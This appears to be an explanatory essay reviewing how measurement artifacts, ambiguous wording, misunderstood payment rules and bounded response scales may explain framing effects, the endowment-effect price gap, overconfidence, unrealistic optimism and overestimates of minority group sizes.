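Mandel has other evidence that context affects how people read these numbers. When he filled in the missing half of the sure option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share answering "at least" fell to 24%, and the wording no longer affected choices. In another experiment he told people that only 200 vaccines were available. Most then read "200 saved" as "at most 200" (71%) and "400 die" as "at least 400" (64%), both of which mean that no more than 200 people survive. An earlier study that gave participants the same explanation found no framing effect.

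### What happens when the numbers are exact

Mandel also ran a more direct test, putting "exactly" in front of the numbers so that participants didn't have to report how they read them. With the original wording, 58% took the sure option in the gain version and 26% took it in the loss version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, from 32 points to 16, but with only about 38 people in each group, this reduction was not statistically significant. Oddly, "exactly" barely changed choices in the gain version. If people had liked the sure option because they hoped for more than 200 survivors, fewer should have chosen it once "exactly" ruled that out.

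In *Exactly*, a post on their research blog Data Colada, Simmons and Nelson (2013) reported repeating the experiment with about 98 people in each group and finding a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Over the latest two years, with 250 students, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. This 38-point gap is larger than the one Mandel found with the original wording.

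McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that framing effects also occur in gambles for money, where the lower-bound reading isn't very plausible. Someone offered a guaranteed $500 does not expect to get more.

### Completing and deleting parts of the options

Chick, Reyna and Corbin removed the ambiguity differently, by training participants to fill in whatever an option left out, and the framing effect survived. They also deleted parts of the gamble to test prospect theory against Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory. In fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the options to a rough gist, such as "some people are saved" against "some are saved or none are". Deleting the outcome in which nobody is saved should remove the effect, because it removes the contrast between some and none. In prospect theory, the same deletion should make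 no difference, because an outcome of zero adds nothing to an option's value (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*).

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports the fullest set of such tests. Each of 1,697 US adults made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay varied which halves of the descriptions of the sure option and the gamble participants saw. Here are five of the comparisons as they would apply to the original problem.

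| What participants read | Chose the gamble, gain version | Chose the gamble, loss version | Framing effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| Usual sure option, gamble without its "nobody" outcome | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Usual sure option, gamble with only its "nobody" outcome | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| Sure option as "400 not saved" or "200 do not die", complete gamble | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 |

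A researcher can triple the effect or reverse it by choosing which halves of each option to print. A simple scoring rule predicts most of this. A description scores +1 if it mentions only the good half of an option, −1 if it mentions only the bad half, and 0 if it mentions both. The rule uses the gamble's score minus the sure option's. The usual wording gives a difference of −1 in the gain version and +1 in the loss version. In the fourth row the differences are −2 and +2, and the effect is far larger.

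The rule fits two explanations. People may simply respond to whichever half they see. Or they may read the numbers as lower bounds, so that "at least 200 saved" makes an option better and "at least a 2/3 chance of saving nobody" makes it worse. DeKay shows that the simplest version of the lower-bound account produces the same scores as the first explanation. The deletions therefore create difficulties for prospect theory, but they don't show whether anyone misread a number.

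Complete descriptions are more informative because they prevent readers from treating the numbers as lower bounds. If at least 200 of 600 people are saved and at least 400 are not, both numbers must be exact. Most earlier studies had found no framing effect with complete descriptions. *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies* (DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues, 2022) reports one of them, a large metastudy, which is a collection of many tiny studies that each combine the features of a problem differently. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* (DeKay and Garge, 2023) reports that the metastudy also found that the effect shrinks when the gamble's probabilities are extreme, such as 1% or 99%, so the classic problem, with its probability of 1/3, is a favourable place to look for it. In 2024 DeKay and Dou found an effect with complete descriptions, but from only 97 people.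 The 2026 replication had 477 people in that comparison and found it again. DeKay suggests that the earlier studies may have missed the effect because they were typically small.

About 10 of the 24 points thus remain when the options leave nothing to misread. We can't attribute all of the other 14 to misread numbers, because completing the options also makes everyone look at both the deaths and the survivors. Adding the word "exactly" did little to reduce the effect, so the lower-bound reading probably explains only a small part of it. If most of the 14 points come from people attending to the half they were shown and not working out the rest, that is a weakness of judgment, even though a fuller question largely corrects it.

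### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Even a reader who takes every number as exact may have a good reason to respond to the wording. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Sher and McKenzie argue that people need to respond identically only to descriptions that are information equivalent.

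A cup filled to the halfway line is both half full and half empty, but speakers are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before, so the wording is a clue to the cup's past. Sher and McKenzie found the same pattern when they described either a very impressive or a very unimpressive research team to participants and asked them to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention the number of successful projects when the team was impressive. A manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with "20 failures out of 50" is responding to a real regularity in how people talk.

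The inference follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose half of new treatments are better than the standard one, and doctors quote the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the worse ones, quoting the death rate otherwise. Of 100 new treatments, 40 better ones and 20 worse ones are then described by survival rate, so a patient who hears a survival rate should infer a 40/60, or 67%, chance that the treatment is better. Doctors describe the other 10 better ones and 30 worse ones by death rate, so a patient who hears a death rate should infer a 10/40, or 25%, chance. Patients can therefore reasonably react differently to "80% survive" and "20% die", even though both describe the same outcome.

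In a later chapter, *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie trace the usual norm to an easy mistake. Anything that follows from "80% survive" also follows from "20% die". But a patient also learns that the doctor said "80% survive", which is not equivalent to the doctor saying "20% die".

The argument works well when people evaluate one thing, such as a treatment or a team. It is much less convincing for the disease problem, where the same wording describes both options. If describing outcomes as lives saved suggests optimism, it is unclear why that should favour the sure option over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established such a link.

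They defend reversals on the disease problem differently, arguing that people may have no settled preference between saving some people for certain and a chance of saving everyone. Each version would then produce its own constructed preference, and neither choice would be wrong. Kahneman and Tversky had maintained that people who reverse their choices wish they hadn't, but they offered only anecdotes as evidence. When Deborah Frisch asked people who had reversed on this problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the two versions should be treated the same. McKenzie and colleagues had participants rate how reasonable it was to answer the versions differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had done so gave an average rating of 1.3, and the rest gave 0.1. Arguments for and against description invariance barely changed the ratings. People may be defending their own answers here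 too, but they don't all see a mistake.

### When the wording is random

Experiments usually assign the wording at random. If a coin flip decides whether the doctor quotes the survival rate or the death rate, each wording describes better and worse treatments equally often, so the patient's estimate should stay at 50% whichever she hears. Anyone who knows about the coin flip and still prefers the treatment described by its survival rate can't justify that preference by information leakage.

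Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, came close to this test in six experiments with 1,211 participants. In some conditions they made the speaker seem less free to choose the wording, which should have made it less informative. This weakened the framing effect only occasionally, mostly when the same people saw both wordings. The effect shrank consistently in other conditions, where the speaker and listener had competing interests. People evidently treat wording as a hint from the speaker and discount it when they distrust the speaker, but they are much worse at discounting it when the speaker had little choice. Some of the remaining effect probably comes from a habit that serves people well in conversation and misleads them here. Most framing experiments never mention the coin, though, so a participant who assumes that somebody chose the words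 for a reason has not made that mistake.

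## Prices for mugs and the misreading of instructions

Economists often ask people to name prices and pay them based on their answers. Payment gives participants a reason to be truthful, but only if they understand how it works. A long argument about coffee mug experiments is mainly about whether participants understood this.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave mugs to half of a class at random. Owners then marked on a list the prices at which they would sell their mug, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy one. By standard economic theory, the lowest selling price and the highest buying price should be nearly equal for something so cheap. Since the mugs were assigned by chance, about half of them should also change hands. In the first experiment, with 44 students at Cornell, the median seller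 wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The expected number of trades was 11 in each of four rounds, but only one to four took place. Prices hardly changed between rounds, even though participants learned the results each time.

Kahneman and colleagues thought a mug becomes more valuable to someone once she owns it. Thaler had named this the endowment effect, and they derived it from loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. A seller loses a mug and a buyer gains one, so the seller puts a higher price on it. They thought ownership changes what people want, so sellers weren't making a mistake. This contradicts the usual economic assumption that preferences don't depend on what a person owns. Some writers use "endowment effect" for the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices, which can have other causes.

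One possible cause is a habit of bargaining. Sellers at a flea market ask for more than they would accept, and buyers offer less than they would pay. People may do the same in an experiment where it gains them nothing. Kahneman and colleagues recognised this possibility, and another of their experiments bears on it. It included "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or the cash, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87.

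This rules out differences in wealth, but not bargaining habits among sellers, because choosers had nothing to sell. Buyers showed little sign of haggling, or they would have gone well below the choosers. (In a repeat with price tags left on the mugs, they did go lower, at $2.00 against $3.50.)

### How a random price can reveal a value

Some early readers of the study suspected that participants had misstated their values to influence the market price. Kahneman and colleagues therefore ran a version using a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had published in 1964. For a seller, it works like this:

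1. She states the lowest price she would accept.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random.
3. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells and receives the drawn price.
4. If the drawn price is lower than hers, she keeps the item.

A buyer states the highest price she would pay. If the randomly drawn price is no higher than that, she buys at the drawn price. For both buyers and sellers, the stated price determines whether a trade happens, but not how much money changes hands.

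Suppose a seller owns a card that the experimenter will exchange for $2. Here is what she ends up with if she asks for $1, $2 or $3.

| Drawn price | Asks $1 | Asks $2 | Asks $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $2.00 (keeps card) | $2.00 (keeps card) | $2.00 (keeps card) |
| $1.50 | $1.50 (sells) | $2.00 (keeps card) | $2.00 (keeps card) |
| $2.50 | $2.50 (sells) | $2.50 (sells) | $2.00 (keeps card) |
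| $3.50 | $3.50 (sells) | $3.50 (sells) | $3.50 (sells) |

Asking $2 is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. A seller who asks $1 may have to sell the card for $1.50, and one who asks $3 misses the chance to sell it for $2.50.

Suppose the seller wrongly believes that she will receive the price she writes down. She would then gain nothing by asking $2, so she asks for more. If every price from $0 to $4 is equally likely, she thinks that asking x will bring a profit of x − 2 with probability (4 − x)/4, so her best choice is $3. A buyer who makes the same mistake thinks she will pay what she writes, so she expects that offering x will bring a profit of 2 − x with probability x/4, and her best offer is $1. Both know that the card is worth exactly $2, yet the seller's price is three times the buyer's. If the item were a mug, a researcher could easily mistake this gap for an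 endowment effect.

In the random-price version of the mug experiment, the median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price was $2.25. The 59 participants made six trades, compared with the 14.5 expected if ownership made no difference. The instructions stated that participants couldn't influence the price and that truthful answers were in their interest. Participants had also practised by trading tokens whose value was printed on the form, and nearly all of them chose the most profitable prices for the tokens.

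The tokens are good evidence that participants understood the rules. They are weaker evidence that nobody was haggling over the mugs, because participants could write down the value printed on a token, but mug owners had to work out their own lowest price. An owner who has never thought about what a mug is worth to her may do what sellers usually do and ask for more than she would accept.

### Training that made the gap disappear

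In 2005, Plott and Zeiler, in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, noted that experimenters had used many different precautions against misunderstanding, but no agreed set. They decided to use all of them together. Participants were anonymous and collected their earnings in envelopes from someone who didn't know the amounts. The experimenter explained the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure at length, worked through examples of what happens to people who state too much or too little, and took questions. Participants then practised for real money on 14 lotteries, alternating between buying and selling, before they priced a mug. (Some of these lotteries involved no risk, and researchers later argued over what the prices for them meant.)

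Plott and Zeiler found the gap when they repeated the 1990 procedure, but not when they used all the precautions. They concluded that misconceptions about the task caused the gap and that it was not evidence of loss aversion.

The experiment introduced the precautions together, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Paid practice apparently wasn't essential, since the results were similar when participants priced the mug before any lotteries. Commenters in an online discussion of the experiment, *[Link] Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, suggested that the buyers had handled the mugs and may have felt almost as attached to them as the sellers did. Others replied that buyers in the 1990 study had also examined a mug, although it belonged to the person next to them.

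Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed to the lottery data, which Plott and Zeiler had left out of their article. They repeated the procedure and again found no gap for mugs. But in both sets of data, sellers asked significantly more for lottery tickets than buyers offered, and the difference persisted. If the training had corrected a misunderstanding of the payment rule, it should have done so for tickets too.

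In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) answered that the lotteries were only practice and that participants had no training rounds before them. They also found many nonsensical ticket prices, which they took as a sign of confusion. They conceded that their 2005 abstract, which mentioned lotteries and mugs and then reported "no gap", should have been worded differently. In the published reply, Plott and Zeiler (2011) added that people's beliefs about how a lottery would turn out depended on whether they were buying or selling, which would mean that the two groups weren't pricing the same thing.

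Lack of practice is a reasonable explanation for the first few lotteries, but people pricing the last ticket had already priced 13 others. The point about beliefs is better, though it supports only part of their case. An owner who becomes more optimistic about her ticket has misjudged her chances, which is a bias in the ordinary sense, not loss aversion or a misreading of the payment rule.

The mug result is also less secure than it looked, having held up in one replication and failed in another. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate it and found that the gap didn't disappear, either for mugs or for USB sticks. Isoni and colleagues confirmed the mug result, but FORRT's atlas of replications omits their study and lists only the 2015 attempt, which it marks as failed.

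### Most people misprice a $2 card

Cason and Plott published a more direct test of misunderstanding in 2014. They gave students a card that the experimenter would redeem for $2 and had them state a selling price under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. Only 41 of 245 students, or about 17%, came within five cents of $2. After feedback and another try, the share rose to 31%.

Loss aversion can't explain these errors, since nobody has a reason to hold on to a $2 card when offered $2.50. Cason and Plott argued that many students had mistaken the procedure for one in which sellers receive the price they ask for. Their asking prices tended to be too high, as this explanation predicts. They also depended on the highest price the experimenter could draw, which ranged from $4 to $8. A student who understood the rules would ignore this limit, because asking $2 is best at any limit. By the same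 calculation as before, a student who expected to receive her own price should ask $3 when the limit is $4 and $5 when it is $8.

The effect of the limit isn't conclusive by itself, because random responding could also make prices rise with the limit. Students who wrote down a random price between zero and the limit would average $2 with the $4 limit and $4 with the higher one. The two explanations differ most clearly at the $4 limit, where random responding wouldn't make prices too high on average.

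Few students learned from one round of feedback because most of those who misunderstood the rules would have seen nothing go wrong. With a $4 limit on the drawn price, a seller who asks $3 loses out only if the price falls between $2 and $3, which happens a quarter of the time. Her average loss across all draws is 12.5 cents.

### The gap among people who understood the rules

Cason and Plott showed that misunderstanding can produce prices that look like an endowment effect, but not that it had produced the gap for mugs. Later in 2014, economists at the University of Zurich looked for a gap among people who had shown that they understood the procedure.

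Their 139 participants first bought or sold a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs and then did the same with a box of chocolates. Each participant had to say what she would end up with at each of 21 possible prices, and earned a bonus for getting all 21 right on the first attempt. The economists counted a participant as understanding the rules only if she priced the card correctly and made no mistakes on her first attempt in either task.

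About 70% of participants priced the card correctly, compared with 17% in Cason and Plott's experiment. The response format may account for much of the difference. Cason and Plott's students had to name a single price, while those in Zurich decided whether to trade at each price on a list, with the consequences shown alongside. The list let them make a series of simple choices instead of working out a strategy. A list is also less precise, but this matters little to the comparison, because only 23% of Cason and Plott's students came within 50 cents of the right answer. Since the random-price mug experiment of 1990 also used a list, its participants were probably less confused than Cason and Plott's.

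The prices for chocolates, in francs, were as follows.

| Participants | Average buying price | Average selling price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 139 | 4.78 | 8.62 | 3.84 |
| 81 who passed every check | 4.63 | 7.65 | 3.02 |
| 58 who failed at least one | 5.00 | 9.91 | 4.91 |

Excluding everyone who showed any confusion reduces the gap by about a fifth. Among the 81 people who remained, sellers still asked 1.65 times what buyers offered. These people also did better on a test of abstract reasoning, so they may have differed from the others in more than their grasp of the rules, but a misread payment rule is unlikely to explain their gap. They could still have haggled out of habit despite passing the checks, because people can know how a payment works and still feel that a seller ought to ask for more.

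Another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe used no prices, so nobody could misread a pricing rule or drive a hard bargain. Some students received a mug and could swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, while others received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. Of those who started with a mug, 89% kept it. Only 10% of those who started with chocolate swapped it for a mug, although 56% of students given a free choice took the mug. In 2007 Plott and Zeiler disputed the usual interpretation of such results too, and preferred the neutral term "exchange asymmetry".

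The size of the price gap depends heavily on the method. Kahneman and colleagues mention a study of trees in a park in which the average selling price was 77 times the average buying price in a hypothetical survey, but 6.1 times in the first auction that could lead to real payments. For their own mugs, the ratio was about 2.6 under the random-price procedure. The Zurich ratio of 1.65 comes from the most careful screening for confusion, but it covers only one product and one group of students.

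More recent evidence raises doubts about what the two prices measure. In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated* (2017, last revised June 2025), Chapman, Dean and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 US adults, with real money at stake, and found that people's buying and selling prices for a lottery ticket were at best slightly correlated. If each person had a single value for the ticket and ownership raised it by half, the people who offered the most as buyers would also ask the most as sellers. The weak correlation could mean that ownership affects people very differently, or that much of each price is noise. In either case, correcting a selling price by a fixed percentage wouldn't recover what that person would pay.

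### Whether training teaches people what to answer

Training can remove a misunderstanding, but it can also show participants what kind of answer the experimenter wants. Plott and Zeiler told their participants that strategic behaviour had no advantages and that their best strategy was to state their personal value. The experimenter then demonstrated how to find it. Buyers were to start at one cent and work up, and sellers were to start at $100 and work down, until they didn't care whether they ended up with the item or the money.

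There is little sign that participants learned to give matching prices. The instructions didn't say that buying and selling prices should be equal, and the starting points, if they had any influence, would have pushed the two prices apart. The lottery data are also evidence against coaching. The same people switched between buying and selling tickets, so anyone who had learned a rule about equal prices could have used it, but the gap for tickets remained.

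A more plausible worry is that the training changed how people thought about the mug. One commenter in the online discussion objected that Plott and Zeiler had perhaps trained people to overcome the endowment effect, without showing that it didn't exist. Searching step by step for a point of indifference encourages an owner to treat her mug as a sum of money, and this might weaken any reluctance to part with it. The prices of trained participants would then be accurate reports of what they wanted, but poor evidence of what untrained owners want. (Training annotators to choose the way a reward model assumes they do raises the same difficulty.)

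The tokens in the 1990 experiment and the payoff questions in Zurich taught people the payment rule but not how to price a mug or a box of chocolates, and a large gap remained both times. Plott and Zeiler, who made the gap disappear, therefore probably did more than clarify the payment rule. Their demonstration of how to find a price may have made the difference, or the anonymity, or letting buyers handle the mugs. Chance is also possible, since one replication succeeded and one failed. Researchers could find out by adding the precautions one at a time.

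## Confidence and risk ratings distorted by the response scale

Psychologists usually have people rate confidence or risk on a scale with fixed ends, such as 0 to 100 percent, and people who are unsure tend to drift toward the middle. Let w be the weight a person gives to her own judgment, with the rest going to the midpoint:

answer = w × judgment + (1 − w) × midpoint

If w is 0.7, someone who thinks a risk is 1% answers 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 50 = 15.7, and someone who thinks an event is 90% likely answers 78. Small quantities come out too high and large ones too low. The averages would be the same if 70% of people reported what they believe and 30% wrote down a random number between 0 and 100, because those random numbers average 50.

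| Judgment | Average if everyone drifts toward 50 | Average if 30% answer at random | Median if 30% answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 22 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 78 | 78 | 90 |

A researcher can't tell drifting from random responding by averages alone, but the medians would distinguish them. Ordinary slips add to the distortion near the ends of the scale, since someone who means 1% can overshoot by ten points but undershoot by only one.

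The formula also doesn't show where the pull occurs. A person may have a firm belief but report it imprecisely as a number, which is an elicitation artifact. Or she may know little and sensibly hedge toward a typical value, so her answer accurately reports an uncertain judgment. *Cognitive uncertainty*, a paper by the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, describes models of the second kind, in which people who find a probability hard to use fall back on an intermediate default. The same pull can affect the prices people put on lotteries and annotators' ratings of how harmful an output is.

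### Overconfidence in quiz answers

In the standard study of overconfidence, participants answer questions such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, then state their confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. They are calibrated if they are right 70% of the time when they say 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level. Their overconfidence score is their average confidence minus the percentage they got right. The score is usually above zero, and psychologists have attributed this to people searching their memories for evidence that supports their answer, or wanting to think well of themselves.

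Calibration researchers group answers by stated confidence, average how often the answers in each group were right, and generally find overconfidence. Another line of research takes events with a known probability, averages the probabilities people stated for them, and generally finds underconfidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) noted this conflict and obtained both results from the same data by switching between the two methods. They showed that random error in people's reports is enough to produce both.

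Suppose a forecaster correctly judges that the chance of rain is 80% on 100 days and 20% on another 100. On a quarter of the days in each group, she reports the other number by mistake. Her average report for the 80% days is 65%, so she looks underconfident. But she also reports "80%" on 100 days, of which 75 have an 80% chance of rain and 25 have a 20% chance. It rains on about 65 of those 100 days, so she looks overconfident too. Her underlying judgment is correct, but anyone using her forecasts should still treat "80%" as 65%.

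The hard–easy effect seemed to show that overconfidence was more than noise. People are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the change occurring at about 75% correct. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that most of this pattern comes from the measurement. On a scale from 50 to 100, 75 is the midpoint, so the change would occur there if people's ratings were pulled toward the middle. If ratings give a weight w of 0.7 to the appropriate confidence and 0.3 to the midpoint, people who should be 60% confident report 64.5%, and people who should be 95% confident report 89%.

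Chance also affects both measured difficulty and the overconfidence score, because both are calculated from the same percentage of correct answers. Suppose two sets of questions are equally difficult, and people are 75% confident on both and would get 75% right in the long run. By chance, they get 70% right on the first set and 80% on the second. The first set then looks harder and shows 5 points of overconfidence, while the second looks easier and shows 5 points of underconfidence. Juslin and his co-authors avoided this by using some of the questions to measure difficulty and the rest to measure overconfidence.

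In 17 data sets from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in the percentage correct. Correcting only for errors at the ends of the scale reduced this to 4.1 points, and correcting only for luck reduced it to 4.2. With both corrections it was 2.0 points and no longer statistically significant. This last figure is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 0.7), and Juslin and colleagues warned that errors can accumulate when corrections are combined. Still, the hard–easy effect now looks like poor evidence of how people think. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when the effect should appear and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases.

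Overconfidence also depends on how researchers choose their questions. People asked whether New York or Rome is farther north may pick New York because its winters are colder. The city with colder winters is usually farther north, but here it is Rome. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so their quizzes contain too many questions on which a good clue fails. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 samples of participants who answered questions chosen in the usual way with 35 who answered questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups of samples. Participants got 64% of the chosen questions right and 72% of the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points on the chosen questions and 1 point on the random ones.

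Tversky and the psychologist Dale Griffin had already objected to this kind of comparison because random questions tend to be easier. When Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets with the same percentage correct (65%), overconfidence was 10 points for the chosen questions and 5 for the random ones. So the choice of questions accounts for about half of the overconfidence on hard quizzes. Their model of errors at the ends of the scale would predict 2 or 3 of the remaining 5 points.

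They also reported that they found no study that combined randomly drawn questions, more than 75% correct answers and significant overconfidence. Overconfidence would be hard to detect in such a study, because above 75% the scale pushes people toward underconfidence and could hide a modest bias. Any general overconfidence on two-choice quiz questions seems to be small.

### Ranges that are too narrow

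People are more overconfident when they give a range than when they choose between two answers, and this overconfidence persists across more kinds of task. For example, someone might be asked for a low and a high estimate of a river's length, chosen so that she is 90% sure the true length lies between them. Nine out of ten such ranges should contain the true value, but far fewer do.

Random error can explain part of why people's ranges miss the truth too often. A pull to the middle of the scale can't, because a person who feels unsure can widen her range. Suppose a person's best guesses miss the truth by a standard deviation of 10 km. A range of 16.4 km on either side would then contain the truth 90% of the time. If the figure she writes down also varies randomly around her best guess, with a standard deviation of 10 km, the same range contains the truth only about 76% of the time. Juslin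 and two colleagues found in 1999 that the interaction between random error and the response format accounted for most of the difference between ranges and two-answer questions. They also found a modest bias specific to ranges, in which people don't move far enough from their first guess.

Narrow ranges are still a fault when noise explains them. People whose guesses vary should allow for that, and an engineer who relies on their ranges will see more values fall outside them than she expects, whatever the cause. People may also narrow a range because a very wide one sounds unhelpful, which would be sensible in conversation. But they were told what the 90% meant, so defending them this way requires evidence that they misunderstood it.

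### Optimism about rare misfortunes

Bounded scales have had a bigger effect on research into unrealistic optimism. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On the whole, they rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Later researchers often used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). A student who answers −1 may be right, but a group can't be below its own average, so a negative group mean seems to reveal a bias.

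Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, showed that unbiased people can produce a negative mean too. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with people who already know whether they will get lung cancer, for which the average risk is about 6%. Out of 100 people, the 6 who will get it circle +3, and the other 94 circle only −1. The mean is (6 × 3 − 94 × 1)/100 = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism. To bring the mean to zero, those 6 people would have to circle a number above +15. One earlier study did find a smaller optimism effect on a scale from −100 to +100 than on one from −4 to +4.

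Small samples make things worse. If 6% of people will get a disease, more than half of all random groups of ten contain nobody who will. Everyone in such a group can truthfully report a below-average risk. (Over many studies, the occasional group with too many future patients would balance this out if the scale were wide enough, so sampling distorts the typical study more than the long-run average.)

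The problem remains when people don't know their futures but have some useful evidence, such as a family history. It also interacts with the pull to the middle. Suppose a disease affects 2% of people, but everyone thinks it affects 10%. Each person knows whether she has a warning sign, which is present in 80% of future patients and 20% of everyone else. If she combines this evidence with the 10% correctly, she puts her risk at 31% with the sign and 3% without it. Only 21% of people have the sign, so the average estimate is about 8.7%. These people greatly overestimate their own risk, but they look optimistic because their average estimate is below the 10% they assign to the average person.

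Good events can be used to test the statistical explanation. Wishful thinkers should rate themselves more likely than average to experience them. If the ratings come from the scale, people should look pessimistic about rare good events, because most people will truthfully expect to miss out. Weinstein's list had included fairly common good events, such as owning a home. Harris and colleagues gave 102 female students at Cardiff University a revised list of 40 events with rarer good ones, for instance replacing "living past 80" with "living past 90". On a scale from −5 to +5, the students averaged −0.32 for bad events and −0.46 for good ones. They thought themselves more likely than average to own a home (+1.28) and less likely to marry a millionaire (−1.52). Perceived frequency explained 58% of the variation between events, and perceived desirability explained none by itself.

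These results are strong evidence against wishful thinking as the source of the comparative ratings, but the students may still have made a mistake. People may consider their own small chance of a rare event and forget that everybody else's chance is small too. Psychologists call this egocentrism, and it predicts nearly the same pattern. Harris and colleagues accept that their data fit either explanation, since they were testing for optimism, not errors in general.

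Defenders of the optimism bias have moved to a different experiment. Participants estimate their own risk of a misfortune, learn the average risk, then estimate their own again. They tend to revise their estimate more when the news is good. Punit Shah, working with Harris, Hahn and others, argued in 2016 that statistical flaws affect this method too. Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017). They applied the critics' method of analysis to their own data and still found the asymmetry. They also reported finding it for good events after correcting what they saw as confounds in the critics' experiments. Their reply doesn't support the older comparative ratings, though, because people could revise their beliefs too readily after good news even if every negative mean on the −3 to +3 scale were an artifact.

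### Guesses about the size of minority groups

Americans guess that 30% of adults are gay or lesbian and 21% are transgender, according to polls that the research company YouGov published in 2022. YouGov puts the true figures at 3% and 0.6%. In *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) argue that most of the error in such guesses comes from a general tendency to overestimate small proportions of almost anything. Many researchers and journalists have instead attributed it to fear of minorities or to their prominence in the media.

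Their model applies a version of the formula above to odds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a share of 10% has odds of 1 to 9.

log odds(answer) = γ × log odds(true share) + (1 − γ) × log odds(typical share)

Here γ is the weight people give to what they know about the group. If γ is 0.5 and people take 50% as typical, they estimate a group that makes up 1% of the population at 9%, a 10% group at 25%, and a 90% group at 75%. Landy and colleagues consider this adjustment rational. Someone who sees three very tall trees of an unfamiliar species should guess that the species is tall, but not quite as tall as those three, since they may be unusually tall.

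They tested the model on two international surveys. One asked 11,527 people in 14 countries to estimate the size of groups such as Muslims, Christians and the unemployed. A country's average estimate typically differed from the truth by 17 percentage points and from the model's prediction by 6. In the other survey, which asked 38,339 Europeans about immigrants, the differences were 9 points and 5. The average estimate of the immigrant share was too high in every country in the first survey, in some cases by a factor of eight. Yet most of these estimates were lower than the model predicts for a group of that size. If something specific to immigration affects the answers, it seems to lower them.

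Part of the improvement is automatic, because Landy and colleagues fitted the model to the same answers it then explained. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, makes luck an unlikely explanation. It covered 100,170 estimates from 22 countries, and the rescaling account far outperformed explanations based on attitudes to particular groups. People also made the same errors about the share of Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine, which are hard to attribute to prejudice.

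The argument that ignorance doesn't explain these errors is much weaker. Landy and colleagues showed that average answers look like those of people who know the true figures and adjust them. But the adjustment is rational only for someone who is unsure, and γ measures how much people know. In a country where nobody knew anything about the population, γ would be 0 and every group would get the same estimate. A mixture of well-informed people and people answering at random would also produce averages shifted toward the middle. Landy and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to be perfectly informed, and that those who feel threatened by minorities may give higher estimates because they are more uncertain, more hostile, or both.

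Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, object that some of the error arises before people choose a number. In their earlier experiments, participants saw sets of Black and White faces and estimated the proportions. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%, which a pull toward any typical minority share below 50% can't produce. Participants also overestimated the share of Black faces when it was 25% by more than they overestimated the share of White faces when it was 25%. Kardosh and Sklar conclude that members of minorities stand out and are memorable.

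Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues disputed the comparison between Black and White faces in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (2022), pointing out that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones. Kardosh and Sklar cite a preregistered replication in support of the comparison. Even if they are right, viewing a set of faces is quite unlike guessing a national statistic. They accept that rescaling also contributes to survey answers.

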